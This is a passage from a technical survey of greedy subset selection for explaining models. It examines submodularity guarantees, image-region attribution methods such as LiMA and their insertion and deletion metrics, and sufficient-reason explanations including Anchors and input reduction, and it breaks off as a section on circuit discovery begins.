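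A guarantee for a surrogate may not carry over to the true objective, even if the surrogate ranks all sets correctly. Bian and colleagues discuss an objective F, the determinant of a matrix built from the selected items, whose logarithm is submodular while F itself is supermodular. Greedy selection picks the same items for both because the logarithm preserves order. But a 63% guarantee for log F does not give a 63% guarantee for F. If the best value of F is 1,000, a set with 63% of its logarithm has a value of only 79, or 8% of the best. Any percentage therefore applies only on the scale on which the objective was submodular, whether that is a probability, its logarithm or some other score.

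A surrogate can also go wrong by ignoring what happens to the set after selection. Suppose prompt A reveals failures 1 to 100, B reveals 1 to 99, and C reveals only failure 101. With two picks, greedy selection takes A and C, which cover 101 failures, the most any pair can. If A later becomes unusable, perhaps because developers have trained the model on it, the remaining prompt covers only one failure. A and B together cover 100 failures, and at least 99 if either prompt is lost. Bogunovic and colleagues note that greedy selection can perform arbitrarily badly after such deletions even when the objective is submodular. They propose filling part of the budget with the items that score best individually, as a reserve.

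## Choosing the input regions that explain a prediction

An image classifier may label a photograph "goldfinch" because of the bird's wing or the thistle under the bird. Attribution methods try to identify the parts of an input that a model's output depends on. Greedy attribution treats this as choosing a subset from a ground set of one image's regions. The objective scores a fixed model's response to a copy of the image in which only the selected regions are visible.

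1. Cut the image into regions. These can be square patches or superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Start with a black image. Reveal each remaining region in turn, next to the regions already selected, and compute the score.
3. Keep the region that gives the highest score, and repeat until k regions are visible or the search has ranked them all.

The search only requires running the model, so it also works when the model's internals are inaccessible. For an image divided into 49 regions, ranking all of them takes 1,225 evaluations of the objective.

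How an image is divided into regions affects the results. In the 2024 paper *Less is More*, Chen and colleagues divided each bird photograph into a 10 × 10 grid, ranked the 100 patches with an existing attribution method, and grouped every four consecutive patches in the ranking. Their greedy search then ranked the 25 groups. A region can therefore consist of four patches from different parts of the image, which the search can't separate. The results were worse when the grouping didn't use the attribution method's ranking.

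### Judging a ranking by insertion and deletion

Chen and colleagues judge rankings by two metrics from a 2018 paper by Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko. Insertion starts from a black image and reveals the regions from most to least important, recording the model's output for the class in question after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Deletion starts from the full image and blacks out the regions in the same order. A lower area is better, because the output should fall sharply once the important regions are gone.

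Suppose an image has four regions of equal size. As the regions appear in ranked order, the probability of the predicted class goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Averaging the probabilities before and after each step, and then averaging those results, gives an insertion score of 0.70. If blacking out the regions in the same order takes the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, the same calculation gives a deletion score of 0.225.

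After deletion removes the top i of n regions, the bottom n − i remain visible. Insertion would reveal the same regions after n − i steps if it started from the bottom of the ranking. If both metrics use black for hidden regions, a ranking's deletion score therefore equals the insertion score of the reversed ranking. In a good ranking, the top regions produce the model's response by themselves and the bottom regions do not.

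### The claimed 63% bound

The objective in *Less is More* adds up four scores with equal weights:

- The confidence score is 1 minus the uncertainty of a specially trained version of the network when it sees only the selected regions.
- The diversity score (the paper's name for it is "effectiveness") takes each selected region, measures the distance from its features to those of the nearest other selected region, and adds up these distances. Features are the numbers by which a network represents an image internally, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors.
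- The consistency score is the cosine similarity between the features of the selected regions, shown together, and a target. The target is either the features of the whole image or the classifier's weights for one class.
- The collaboration score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the same target and the features of the image with the selected regions blacked out. It is high when the rest of the image no longer resembles the target.

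Chen and colleagues state that the sum is submodular (Lemma 1) and monotone (Lemma 2). Both lemmas assume that the region being added "is contributing to model interpretation". Chen and colleagues then cite the 1978 theorem for the 63% bound.

The theorem requires that the empty set, here a black image, score zero, but the proof doesn't establish this. The proofs of the two lemmas have larger problems.

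### Differences of about zero

Proving submodularity means comparing a region's marginal gain on a small set with its gain on a larger one. For the confidence, consistency and collaboration scores, Chen and colleagues approximate each gain with a first-order Taylor expansion, which multiplies the slope of the network's output by the change in the pixels. They argue that because a single region is small, both gains are small and their difference is "≈ 0".

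But submodularity depends on the sign of this difference. If a region adds 0.001 to the score of the small set and 0.002 to that of the large one, the difference is about zero, yet the region's contribution has doubled, which violates submodularity.

Such small violations can add up. Suppose an image has 100 regions and its score is the square of the fraction that is visible. The first region adds 0.0001 and the last adds 0.0199, so every gain is tiny, as is the difference between any two gains. Yet the function is supermodular, and its submodularity ratio γ is 0.01, close to the worst possible value. The gains can't all be negligible, because they add up to the whole difference in score between a black image and the full one.

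A first-order expansion is also unsuited to this question because it treats the regions as additive around any given image. It omits the second-order terms, which describe how one region changes the effect of another and therefore capture redundancy and complementarity.

### The diversity score

Chen and colleagues do argue that the diversity score's marginal gain has a particular sign. When a new region joins a set, the gain is the distance from that region to its nearest neighbour, minus an amount ε. The ε is subtracted because the new region may now be the nearest neighbour of regions that were previously further from any other.

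The proof is correct that the distance can only shrink as the set grows, but its next step, that ε can only grow, is false. The argument for that step is that a larger set has more regions to which the newcomer might be close. But those regions may already have close neighbours, in which case the newcomer shortens none of their distances.

A counterexample that is not in the paper needs only points on a line:

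- The points 0 and 10 are each 10 away from their nearest neighbour, so the score is 20. Adding 5 leaves three points whose nearest neighbours are 5 away. The score becomes 15, a change of −5.
- The points 0, 1, 9 and 10 are each 1 away from their nearest neighbour, so the score is 4. Adding 5 leaves those distances alone and contributes a distance of 4. The score becomes 8, a change of +4.

The second set contains the first, yet adding the same point produces a larger gain there, so the score is not submodular. The loss of 5 shows that it is not monotone either. The score also fails both properties with the cosine distance used in the paper. Adding a vector at 45° to vectors at 0° and 90° changes the score by −1.12, while adding it to vectors at 0°, 5°, 85° and 90° changes it by +0.23.

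The violation also occurs when both gains are positive, so it remains even if a point that lowers the score isn't "contributing" and the lemma doesn't cover it. Adding the point 10 to {0, 6} raises the score by 2, and adding it to {0, 5, 6} raises it by 4.

A sum can be submodular even if one of its parts is not, because the other parts may compensate. But they cannot do so if, as in the proof, the other three scores contribute differences of about zero. The whole objective's difference then has the same sign as the diversity score's, which can be positive or negative. The diversity score can also grow more than the others, because it is a sum over all the selected regions, while the others stay within fixed limits.

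On Celeb-A, a set of celebrity photographs, removing the diversity score lowered insertion from 0.575 to 0.262, a far bigger loss than removing any other part caused. On the bird photographs, removing it made almost no difference (0.726 against 0.723).

### Regions that lower the score

The proof of monotonicity assumes that the added region contributes, which for three of the four scores means that the score's slope in the region's direction is positive. The lemma then amounts to saying that the score rises when a region that raises it is added. For the diversity score, Chen and colleagues argue that ε will be small because the search selects effective regions. But ε can be larger than the new distance. For example, when 5 is added to 0 and 10, ε is 10 and the new distance is 5.

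This assumption isn't enough for the 1978 theorem, which requires that adding the greedy picks to the best set doesn't lower its value. Each greedy pick raised the value of the set it joined during the search, but it may lower the value of the best set, which contains different regions. Monotonicity requires that adding any region to any set never lowers the set's value, even when the region is a patch of background that makes the bird look like another species.

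The paper's results suggest that monotonicity doesn't hold. Chen and colleagues report that a few regions can give the model more confidence than the whole image. They also searched 400 misclassified bird photographs for regions that favour the correct species. When an attribution method called HSIC-Attribution supplied the initial ranking, the highest confidence in the correct species that the search reached averaged 0.45, compared with 0.25 when regions were revealed in HSIC-Attribution's own order. The paper attributes the errors to the regions that remained hidden. Class confidence differs from the four-part objective, but the objective's consistency score is designed to follow it, and that score can't be monotone if showing more of the image weakens the response to the target class.

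Most of the weaker guarantees in the previous section still require monotonicity or submodularity, so they also do not apply to an objective that has neither.

### Greedy search without a guarantee

Greedy search over image regions predates the claim that it has a 63% bound. *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) introduced Streak, which processes each item once, in random order, and keeps the item if its marginal gain reaches a threshold. Several copies run in parallel with different thresholds, and Streak returns the best set they find.

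Elenberg and colleagues proved that Streak achieves a constant fraction of the optimum if the items arrive in random order and the objective is monotone with a positive submodularity ratio γ. The guaranteed fraction is only 1.6% even with γ = 1, and 0.3% with γ = 0.5, but they call the bound loose and expect real performance to be better. They also proved that if the items arrive in an unfavourable order, no one-pass algorithm with limited memory can guarantee any constant fraction, even at γ = 0.5. Such an algorithm can't distinguish an item that is worthless until its partner arrives from one that is always worthless, so it can't determine which to keep.

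Elenberg and colleagues applied Streak to choosing features for a regression, where the required properties hold under mild conditions, and to explaining why a neural network had assigned a photograph to one of five types of flower. For the photographs, the objective was the probability the network gave the label when it saw at most 5 of about 30 superpixels. They state that this function is "neither monotone nor submodular in general". As evidence for using Streak on images, they give examples in which it picks out the flower and report that it ran about ten times faster than LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the image.

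In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a ranking at level k as the value of its top k features divided by the best value that any k features can reach. An approximation guarantee would put a lower bound on this ratio. They note that greedy selection has such a guarantee for weakly submodular functions, but they don't claim that their own objectives are weakly submodular, and they call finding realistic assumptions "a major open problem".

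Greedy PIG adapts integrated gradients, an attribution technique that fades the input in from a blank baseline and averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way. Plain integrated gradients scores all features at once, so if an image contains several copies of the most useful feature, they all get the same high score and can fill the top of the ranking, although one would have been enough. Greedy PIG instead selects the top-scoring features, fixes them as visible, and recomputes the scores for the rest, so redundant copies no longer get credit for information that is already visible.

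Greedy PIG can also find complementary features that ordinary greedy selection misses. In the three-item example from the previous section, a and b are worth far more together than apart. The simplest continuous version of this function is 0.1a + 0.1b + 0.8ab + 0.15c, with each variable running from 0 to 1. When all three fade in at once, the average slope is 0.1 + 0.8/2 = 0.5 for both a and b, and 0.15 for c. If it selects one feature per round, Greedy PIG therefore takes a and then b, the best pair, whereas ordinary greedy selection starts with c. This advantage depends on how the model responds to half-faded inputs, which the values of the sets don't determine. A network's response to a half-faded wing might have little to do with its response to a fully visible one.

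### How LiMA dropped the bound

LiMA, a later method from the same group as the 2024 paper, keeps the four kinds of score but puts most of the weight on consistency (20) and collaboration (5), with only 0.05 for confidence and 0.01 for diversity. It also replaces the groups of patches with superpixels or a segmentation model's output, so it no longer needs another attribution method to start.

The first version of the LiMA paper, from April 2025, still included both lemmas, again only for regions that contribute. Chen and colleagues claimed a bound of 1 − 1/e − ε for a faster search that ranks regions from both ends at once, where ε reflects the chance that the search has already discarded the regions it needed. This version also described how to handle a region whose marginal effect is negative, which cannot happen if the objective is monotone.

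The current version, from October 2026, makes no claim to a bound. It describes the objective as able to accommodate both redundant and complementary regions, "without assuming that the objective is globally submodular or monotone". That is a good reason to drop the claim, since submodularity excludes complementary regions. The authors justify the choice of scores by experiments in which they removed each one, and they add that these experiments are not evidence of submodularity. (The paper's title still promises a "minimal" subset, but greedy selection alone doesn't ensure minimality, and finding a smallest sufficient set is computationally hard in general.)

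Chen and colleagues also measured how abruptly models respond. On the insertion curves of 1,000 correctly classified images for each of three models, they counted the steps at which adding one region raised or lowered the response by more than 0.5. Models pretrained on web-scale data had more such steps than models pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1K collection, and ImageBind, a large model that handles images, sound and other kinds of data, had even more. In a second experiment with ImageBind, drops of more than 0.5 were more common on 1,000 misclassified images than on 1,000 correctly classified ones, and hiding the regions responsible could correct the prediction.

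These counts bear on the 2024 proof in three ways:

- A region that changes the response by more than 0.5 is not small in the sense that the Taylor expansions require.
- A large rise after a smaller one rules out submodularity along a plain greedy path, if the response is the objective. When greedy selection maximizes a submodular function, each gain is at most as large as the one before, because the later pick was already available earlier and would have added at least as much then.
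- A fall of more than 0.5 rules out monotonicity, and by a wide margin. If the response lies between 0 and 1, any monotone function must be off by at least a third, in relative terms, on one of the two sets involved. The guarantee for approximately submodular functions in the previous section tolerates errors well below 1/k, so it can't cover such an image when k is more than a few regions.

These counts show that the response can violate both properties severely, and more often in larger models. LiMA's objective is a weighted sum built from that response, so the counts don't prove that the objective violates them on every image.

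Jiao, Chen and colleagues take the same view in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026), whose joint first authors include the first author of LiMA. They cite the standard guarantee for monotone submodular objectives, then explain that their own score comes from a model's nonlinear responses and may not be submodular for every model and input. They describe their search as inspired by submodular optimization and don't rely on a formal guarantee.

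### What high insertion scores can show

The case for greedy attribution now rests on its performance, which is strong on insertion and deletion. Chen and colleagues report that LiMA improves on leading alternatives by an average of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, LiMA scored 0.744 for insertion, while the best method from outside their group scored 0.535. In a test on ImageBind, plain greedy selection scored 0.810, compared with 0.746 for LiMA's faster two-ended search, but took 32 seconds per image instead of 20.

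For anyone who wants a few regions that trigger the model's response by themselves, this is direct evidence that the method works. It's also expected, because the search optimizes nearly what the insertion and deletion scores measure. The insertion score averages the model's response to the selected regions over every length of the ranking, and the consistency score measures that response at each step. The collaboration score is similarly close to the deletion score, since it rewards a weak response to the regions that remain. In Jiao and colleagues' version, the consistency score exactly equals the height of the insertion curve at each step, because both are the model's output for the predicted class when only the selected regions are visible.

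In LiMA's experiments on 100 images with CLIP, removing the consistency score cut insertion from 0.798 to 0.625 but slightly improved deletion. Removing the collaboration score mainly worsened deletion, which rose from 0.120 to 0.253 (lower is better), but also cut insertion to 0.718.

Results are more mixed on μFidelity, a metric that resembles the objective less. It measures how well the importance a method assigns to parts of the image correlates with the drop in the model's score when those parts are hidden. The table shows some of LiMA's results for ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, on 5,000 correctly classified photographs.

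| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiMA | 0.654 | 0.057 | 0.420 |
| RISE (random masks, weighted by the model's output) | 0.492 | 0.110 | 0.383 |
| HSIC-Attribution (statistical dependence between masks and output) | 0.445 | 0.087 | 0.581 |
| Saliency (slope of the output for each pixel) | 0.261 | 0.115 | 0.456 |
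| Integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.052 | 0.182 |

LiMA is far ahead on insertion, but both HSIC-Attribution and the simple saliency method beat it on μFidelity. Across the eight combinations of model and data for which Chen and colleagues report μFidelity, LiMA comes first in five, never by more than about 0.02, and loses the other three. They point out that μFidelity may not capture the quality of an attribution, because a network's output isn't a linear combination of its inputs. The objection is fair, since if two regions matter only together, no separate scores for them can predict the effect of hiding either one, both or neither. Even so, LiMA's large advantage on the metrics it nearly optimizes mostly disappears on μFidelity, which it doesn't optimize.

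Integrated gradients has the best deletion score in the table and the worst insertion score, which shows another weakness of the metrics. Deletion is insertion in reverse order, so ResNet-101 responds weakly to the pixels whether they are added from the top of the ranking or from the bottom. This is probably because integrated gradients ranks individual pixels, and scattered pixels on a black background are unlike the network's training images. A method can therefore get a low deletion score by destroying the image quickly, without finding what the model relies on. For the same reason, methods that reveal whole superpixels have an advantage on insertion.

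High scores don't show that the selected set is close to optimal either, because insertion compares one method's ranking with another's rather than with the best possible set, which is the reference for the 63% bound. For small problems, we can measure how close the greedy result is to the best one by evaluating every set. Elenberg and colleagues chose 5 of 30 superpixels, which allows 142,506 sets. In LiMA's timings, ResNet-101 processes 500 masked images in about 0.84 seconds, so a single graphics card could evaluate all of these sets for one photograph in roughly four minutes. This would give the exact ratio of the greedy result to the best one.

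Even a perfect approximation ratio compares only sets made from the same regions, and the choice of regions can matter more than the search. Chen and colleagues ran LiMA with the same objective and search on photographs divided in two ways, into superpixels and into the objects and parts found by a segmentation model. In three examples, the selected set covered 22% of the image on average with superpixels and 67% with segments. In three others, segments did better, with 18% against 61% for superpixels. They chose these examples to illustrate the two kinds of failure, so the figures don't show how often either occurs. Even with a valid 63% guarantee, a search could still return most of the picture, because a single large segment may combine helpful and harmful parts that the search can't separate.

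Insertion tests whether regions are sufficient to produce a response on a black background, not whether the model relied on them when it saw the whole image. If an image contains two equally good cues, either one may be sufficient. The metrics also don't measure whether the regions make sense to people. In one photograph of a clownfish, HSIC-Attribution highlighted the fish more neatly, but the model, LanguageBind, didn't respond as those regions appeared. It did respond to the regions LiMA chose, which included the fish and some of its surroundings. For misclassified images, the current version of the LiMA paper describes the selected regions as evidence about what would change the model's output, not as formally identified causes of the error.

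The scores depend on the model as well as on the explanation. Jiao and colleagues used greedy search to find regions that support a prediction, then retrained the model so that flipped or rotated copies of the image would give the same regions in the same order. On ViT-B/16, an image classifier, retraining improved insertion by 52.1% and deletion by 62.2%, and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. Part of the training loss rewards the model for responding strongly to the selected regions alone, so some of the improvement in insertion comes from optimizing something close to the metric. A difference in insertion scores is evidence that one explanation method is better than another only if both explain the same model.

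## Finding the smallest set of features that fixes a prediction

Greedy attribution limits the number of regions and maximizes a score. Many other explanation methods instead set a requirement, such as "the prediction must stay the same with 95% probability", and look for the smallest set of input features that meets it. The ground set is now the input's features, which may be words, pixels or table columns. Because the set is meant to be minimal, the most important question is whether the requirement is monotone.

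### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features that, if held at their input values, keeps the model's prediction the same whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the prediction if their values change while all the others stay fixed. For example, if a loan model rejects everyone with a credit score below 500, the credit score alone is a sufficient reason for rejecting an applicant who scores 450, and every contrastive reason for that rejection must include the score.

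These strict definitions are demanding, since one odd combination of the other features is enough to disqualify a set. The probabilistic versions draw values at random instead:

- A set S is a δ-sufficient reason if the prediction survives with probability at least δ when S keeps its values and the model receives random values for the rest. Call this probability the sufficient value of S.
- S is a δ-contrastive reason if the prediction changes with probability at least δ when the features in S take random values and the rest stay as they are. This contrastive value is 1 minus the sufficient value of the features outside S.

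All of these are local, meaning they explain one prediction. The global versions average the same probabilities over inputs. A global reason uses the same features for every input, so it describes what a model depends on in general and doesn't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats all the variants as one problem of finding a small set of features whose value reaches δ.

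Strict local sufficiency is monotone, because fixing more features cannot break a guarantee that already holds for all their values. Greedy deletion therefore returns a subset-minimal set, by the proof in the first section. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that each sufficiency test is fast for a decision tree. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a sufficient set with the fewest features, even for decision trees.

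### How the local probabilistic version fails

Neither the sufficient value nor the contrastive value is monotone. One example is the model "x1 or x2", which outputs 1 if at least one of two bits is 1. The bits are fair and independent, and the input is (0, 1), so the prediction is 1. With nothing fixed, three of the four possible inputs give 1, so the sufficient value is 0.75. Fixing x1 at 0 makes the output depend on x2 alone, which lowers the value to 0.5. Fixing x2 as well raises it to 1. The contrastive value is 0.5 if only x2 varies and drops to 0.25 if both bits vary.

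As a result, greedy deletion can get stuck. Suppose two features each take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and the model outputs 0 if exactly one feature is 0 and outputs 1 otherwise. For the input (0, 0), the model predicts 1, and the required probability is 0.5.

1. Deletion starts with both features fixed, where the value is 1.
2. If it frees either feature, the prediction survives only when that feature happens to be 0 again. The value is 1/3, which is too low, so deletion keeps both features.
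3. With nothing fixed, the model outputs 1 if both features are 0 (probability 1/9) or neither is (4/9). The value is 5/9, so the empty set qualifies.

Deletion returns both features although neither is needed. Arenas and colleagues give a similar example with three bits and δ = 5/8, and the gap between the set deletion returns and the smallest sufficient set grows with the number of features. For example, suppose a model takes ten fair bits and outputs 0 only when exactly one bit differs from the input being explained. The empty set has a value of 99%, but freeing any one bit from the full set lowers the value to 50%, so at δ = 0.9 deletion keeps all ten.

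The gain from fixing a feature can also shrink or grow as other features are fixed, so the sufficient value is neither submodular nor supermodular. Bassan and colleagues show this with the model "(x1 or x2) and x3", fair bits and the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing x1 adds 1/8 to the sufficient value when no other feature is fixed, nothing when x2 is already fixed, and 1/4 when x3 is already fixed.

### What averaging over inputs changes

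For "x1 or x2", the table shows how fixing x1 affects each input's sufficient value.

| Input | Nothing fixed | x1 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The loss on (0, 1) remains, but gains elsewhere outweigh it. Bassan and colleagues proved that gains always at least offset such losses. The global sufficient value is the sum of the squared class probabilities for each setting of the fixed features, averaged over the settings. Fixing one more feature splits each setting into cases whose class probabilities average to the old ones. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the value cannot fall. This holds for any model and any distribution of inputs.

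A second result assumes that the features are independent. The gain from fixing a feature t depends on the squared difference that t makes to the class probabilities. While another feature i is free, that difference is an average over the values of i. Fixing i replaces the square of this average with an average of squares, so the gain from t cannot shrink. The global sufficient value is therefore supermodular. In the example, fixing x2 adds 0.125 on its own and 0.25 once x1 is fixed. The global contrastive value measures the effect of letting features vary instead of fixing them, which reverses the order of the gains and makes it submodular. Letting one bit vary adds 0.25, and letting the second vary adds only 0.125.

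| Value | Monotone? | Marginal gains |
|---|---|---|
| Local sufficient or contrastive | No | Neither submodular nor supermodular |
| Global sufficient | Yes | Supermodular if features are independent |
| Global contrastive | Yes | Submodular if features are independent |

When features aren't independent, only monotonicity is guaranteed. Bassan and colleagues consider a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2, on data where the two bits agree 70% of the time. Fixing x2 raises the global sufficient value from 0.52 to 0.60, because x2 carries information about x1. Once x1 is fixed, the gain from fixing x2 drops from 0.08 to zero, so the function isn't supermodular.

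The monotonicity proof assumes one feature set for all inputs, so it doesn't cover averages over explanations that choose different features for each input. For example, the 2022 paper *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* defines global sufficiency as the average precision of separate local rules.

### Greedy deletion for global reasons

Because both global values are monotone, greedy deletion returns a subset-minimal global reason. Bassan and colleagues show that it runs efficiently for decision trees with independent features, and for any model if the distribution is simply a fixed data set. (The deletion loop printed in the paper stops as soon as any one removal would fail. It should stop only when every removal would, as the accompanying proof assumes.)

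Such a set may be one of very many, which limits what a user can learn from it. For a majority vote over 21 fair bits, there is a δ at which every set of 11 bits is subset-minimal, so there are 352,716 equally good answers.

The set may also be trivial when the distribution is a data set. If a timestamp differs in every row, fixing its value leaves only one row, so the prediction cannot change. The timestamp alone is then a cardinally minimal sufficient reason, even for a model that does not use it. Similarly, a few pixels can identify a photograph in a collection.

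### Greedy selection and the size of the set

Bassan and colleagues approximate a cardinally minimal reason, meaning one with the fewest features, by running greedy selection until the value of the selected set reaches δ. For global contrastive reasons with independent features, they apply Laurence Wolsey's 1982 theorem on covering problems. They state that the greedy set is at most on the order of ln(V/v) times as large as the smallest one, where V is the value of all the features together and v is the smallest value of any single feature. For a data set of |D| points, they bound this by ln(|D|²).

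This second bound is uninformative in practice. A data set with exactly independent features must contain every combination of their values, which takes at least 2^n points for n features that vary, or over a billion for 30 features. With that many points, the bound is at least 1.39n, but no method can return more than n features. The first form can be informative but is optimistic, because the later gains of a submodular function can be much smaller than any single-feature value. The argument in the first section gives a firmer result, which is that if some k features reach δ, about 4.6k greedy picks reach 99% of δ.

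For global sufficient reasons, the stated factor is on the order of 1/(1 − κ) + ln(V/v). The curvature κ is 1 minus the smallest ratio, across all features, of the gain from adding a feature last to the gain from adding it first. For a supermodular function, the last gain is never below the first, so κ is at most 0 and the curvature term is at most 1. With two classes, every set has a value between 0.5 and 1, so the logarithm is at most 0.7. The formula therefore implies a constant factor for every such model, but a small example contradicts this.

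Let a, b and c1 to c8 be fair, independent bits. The model outputs 1 if all eight c's are 1, and otherwise the exclusive-or of a and b. Fixing both a and b gives a global sufficient value of 0.996, but fixing either one alone gains nothing, while fixing any single c gains a tiny amount. At δ = 0.99, greedy selection therefore takes all eight c's before a and b and returns ten features instead of two. Adding more c's makes the ratio between these two set sizes arbitrarily large. κ's ratio is undefined for a and b because their gains are exactly zero, but a very slight bias in both bits fixes that without changing the order of selection. Greedy deletion does well here because it discards the c's and returns a and b.

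### The local problem has no shortcut

For local reasons, Bassan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm stays within any fixed factor of the smallest size, unless P = NP. This holds for neural networks and for tree ensembles, even if free features always take the values of a single reference input. The idea is to hide a logical formula in the model:

1. Take a formula with n variables that is false when all of them are 1. Deciding whether any assignment makes it true is a standard hard problem.
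2. Build a model that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature is 1. Include many extra features that the formula ignores.
3. Explain the input in which every feature is 1, with free features set to 0.
4. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing the variables it sets to 1 preserves the output, so at most n features are enough. Otherwise only the full set works.

The extra features can make the gap between these two answers as large as desired, so any method with a fixed approximation factor would reveal whether the formula can be true. Even deciding whether a contrastive reason exists is hard in this setting.

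The problem is hard even for decision trees. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree and every δ, even when the features are independent fair bits. Finding a δ-sufficient reason with the fewest features is hard for every fixed δ, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that approximating this minimum size is also hard.

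Deletion does work if changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a positive prediction negative. "x1 or x2" is such a model, although its local value isn't monotone. In a positive prediction, freeing a feature whose value is 0 never hurts, so deletion can remove all of these features. Among the features with value 1, the sufficient value is monotone. Arenas and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for trees whose branches share few features, and they used general-purpose logic solvers on practical instances, solving some from the MNIST handwritten digits among others.

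### Independence in text and images

Features of text and images are far from independent. "San" makes "Francisco" likely, and neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same value. If two pixels always match, fixing one also fixes the other, so adding the second gains nothing and supermodularity fails. Columns of a table may be closer to independent, but age, income and marital status are also related.

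A user can make the features independent by sampling each word or pixel separately. The theorems then hold, but for scrambled sentences and speckled images that the model was never trained on. Sampling the rest of an image to match the fixed pixels is more realistic, but it requires a generative model. Global monotonicity still holds in this case, but the values are now estimates, and Bassan and colleagues leave open how large the estimation error can be before a minimality guarantee fails.

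### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with an if-then rule. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" is an anchor if the classifier's output stays positive for at least 95% of altered sentences that keep both words. The share of these sentences for which the output stays positive is the rule's precision, which is the local sufficient value under a chosen way of altering inputs. The rule's coverage is the share of all altered inputs to which it applies.

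The basic algorithm selects greedily by estimated precision and stops when sampling shows with high confidence that the precision is high enough. The statistical guarantee covers only precision. Ribeiro and colleagues say the method tries to find a short rule, but they don't claim it finds the shortest. They also acknowledge that their altered images, which paste the fixed regions over another picture, are unrealistic.

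*A Sea of Words* (2022) reports that the default implementation of Anchors put the word "indie" into four anchors for a model that ignores it. An exhaustive search would provably never include such a word, and the paper conjectures that the search procedure is the cause. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) replaced the greedy search in Anchors with a constraint solver and got lower precision errors on all its benchmarks, although Anchors was fast, taking under a second per explanation.

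An anchor that meets the 95% precision threshold can still fail on some inputs. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) checked anchors and similar explanations against all possible inputs and found that most were not strict sufficient reasons. That standard is higher than 95% precision, but readers may assume anchors meet it when they hear that the other features "do not matter". *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proved that an anchor with imperfect precision reveals nothing about a decision tree of unlimited depth, since the tree can still behave in any way while meeting the threshold. Anchors are informative if the tree's depth is bounded or the precision is perfect.

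*MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the Anchors method and keeps its goal of maximizing coverage above a precision threshold. An anchor is best described as a short rule that meets the threshold on the chosen alterations. Calling it minimal, even locally, would require another pass to test whether each condition can be deleted.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a small set of features that keeps a model's score above a threshold when a mask, usually the average value, replaces everything else. Their search has two stages:

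1. Starting from the full input, repeatedly mask the feature whose loss lowers the score least, until nothing is left.
2. Restore the features in reverse order, the last one masked first, until the score reaches the threshold.

Carter and colleagues then mask this set and repeat the search on the remaining features, which yields several separate sets that each support the decision. The search continues past the first failure because the score can drop below the threshold and recover later. This is a sensible precaution for a function that isn't monotone. They also say that submodularity is an inappropriate assumption for learned models.

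The paper's definition requires subset-minimality, meaning that no proper subset reaches the threshold, but the paper proves this only for subsets missing a single feature and for the smaller sets the search visited. The single-feature case follows from the masking order. The search forms the next smaller set by removing the least harmful feature, and that set misses the threshold, so the set left by removing any other single feature would miss it too.

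The search can still miss a smaller subset that is off its path. Suppose features *a*, *b* and *c* score 0.9 together, *b* and *c* score 0.4, any other pair scores 0.3, *a* alone scores 0.8, and *b* or *c* alone scores 0.1. The search masks *a* first, so it never tests *a* alone. With a threshold of 0.7, it returns all three features, although *a* would be enough.

Carter and colleagues identify models for which the full definition holds, such as an increasing function of a weighted sum. For a neural network, it is accurate to call each set "locally minimal under this mask". *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applies the method to models of code and describes each set as having a "minimum number of features", which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

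### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly remove the least important word from an input, stopping before the model's prediction changes. They estimate importance from the gradient of the output with respect to each word. A second version uses beam search, which keeps several partly reduced inputs at each step and so finds shorter ones.

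The results were often one or two words long. In one example, a reading model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage. Reducing the question to "did" left the answer unchanged and raised the model's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. This increase after removing words is direct evidence that the function isn't monotone.

When people saw the reduced inputs instead of the full ones, their accuracy fell from 81% to 32% on the reading task and from 76% to 41% on questions about images. They showed little preference for the reduced inputs over random selections of words of the same length. A set of features can therefore preserve the model's prediction without containing anything a person would accept as a reason for it.

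The length of the reduced input also depends on how the model handles fragments. After Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average reduced question in the reading task grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, while accuracy on normal inputs rose from 77.4% to 78.0%.

Input reduction does not guarantee even local minimality. The basic version stops when removing the lowest-ranked word would change the prediction, even if removing another word would not. Beam search tests more reduced inputs, but not all of them, and returns the shortest one it finds that keeps the prediction.

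## Removing network components to find a circuit

Greedy deletion can also be applied to the components inside a network, which then form the ground set. In an image classifier, these might be neurons or filters. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, they are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of some of the components or some of the connections (edges) between them, that is said to carry out some behaviour.

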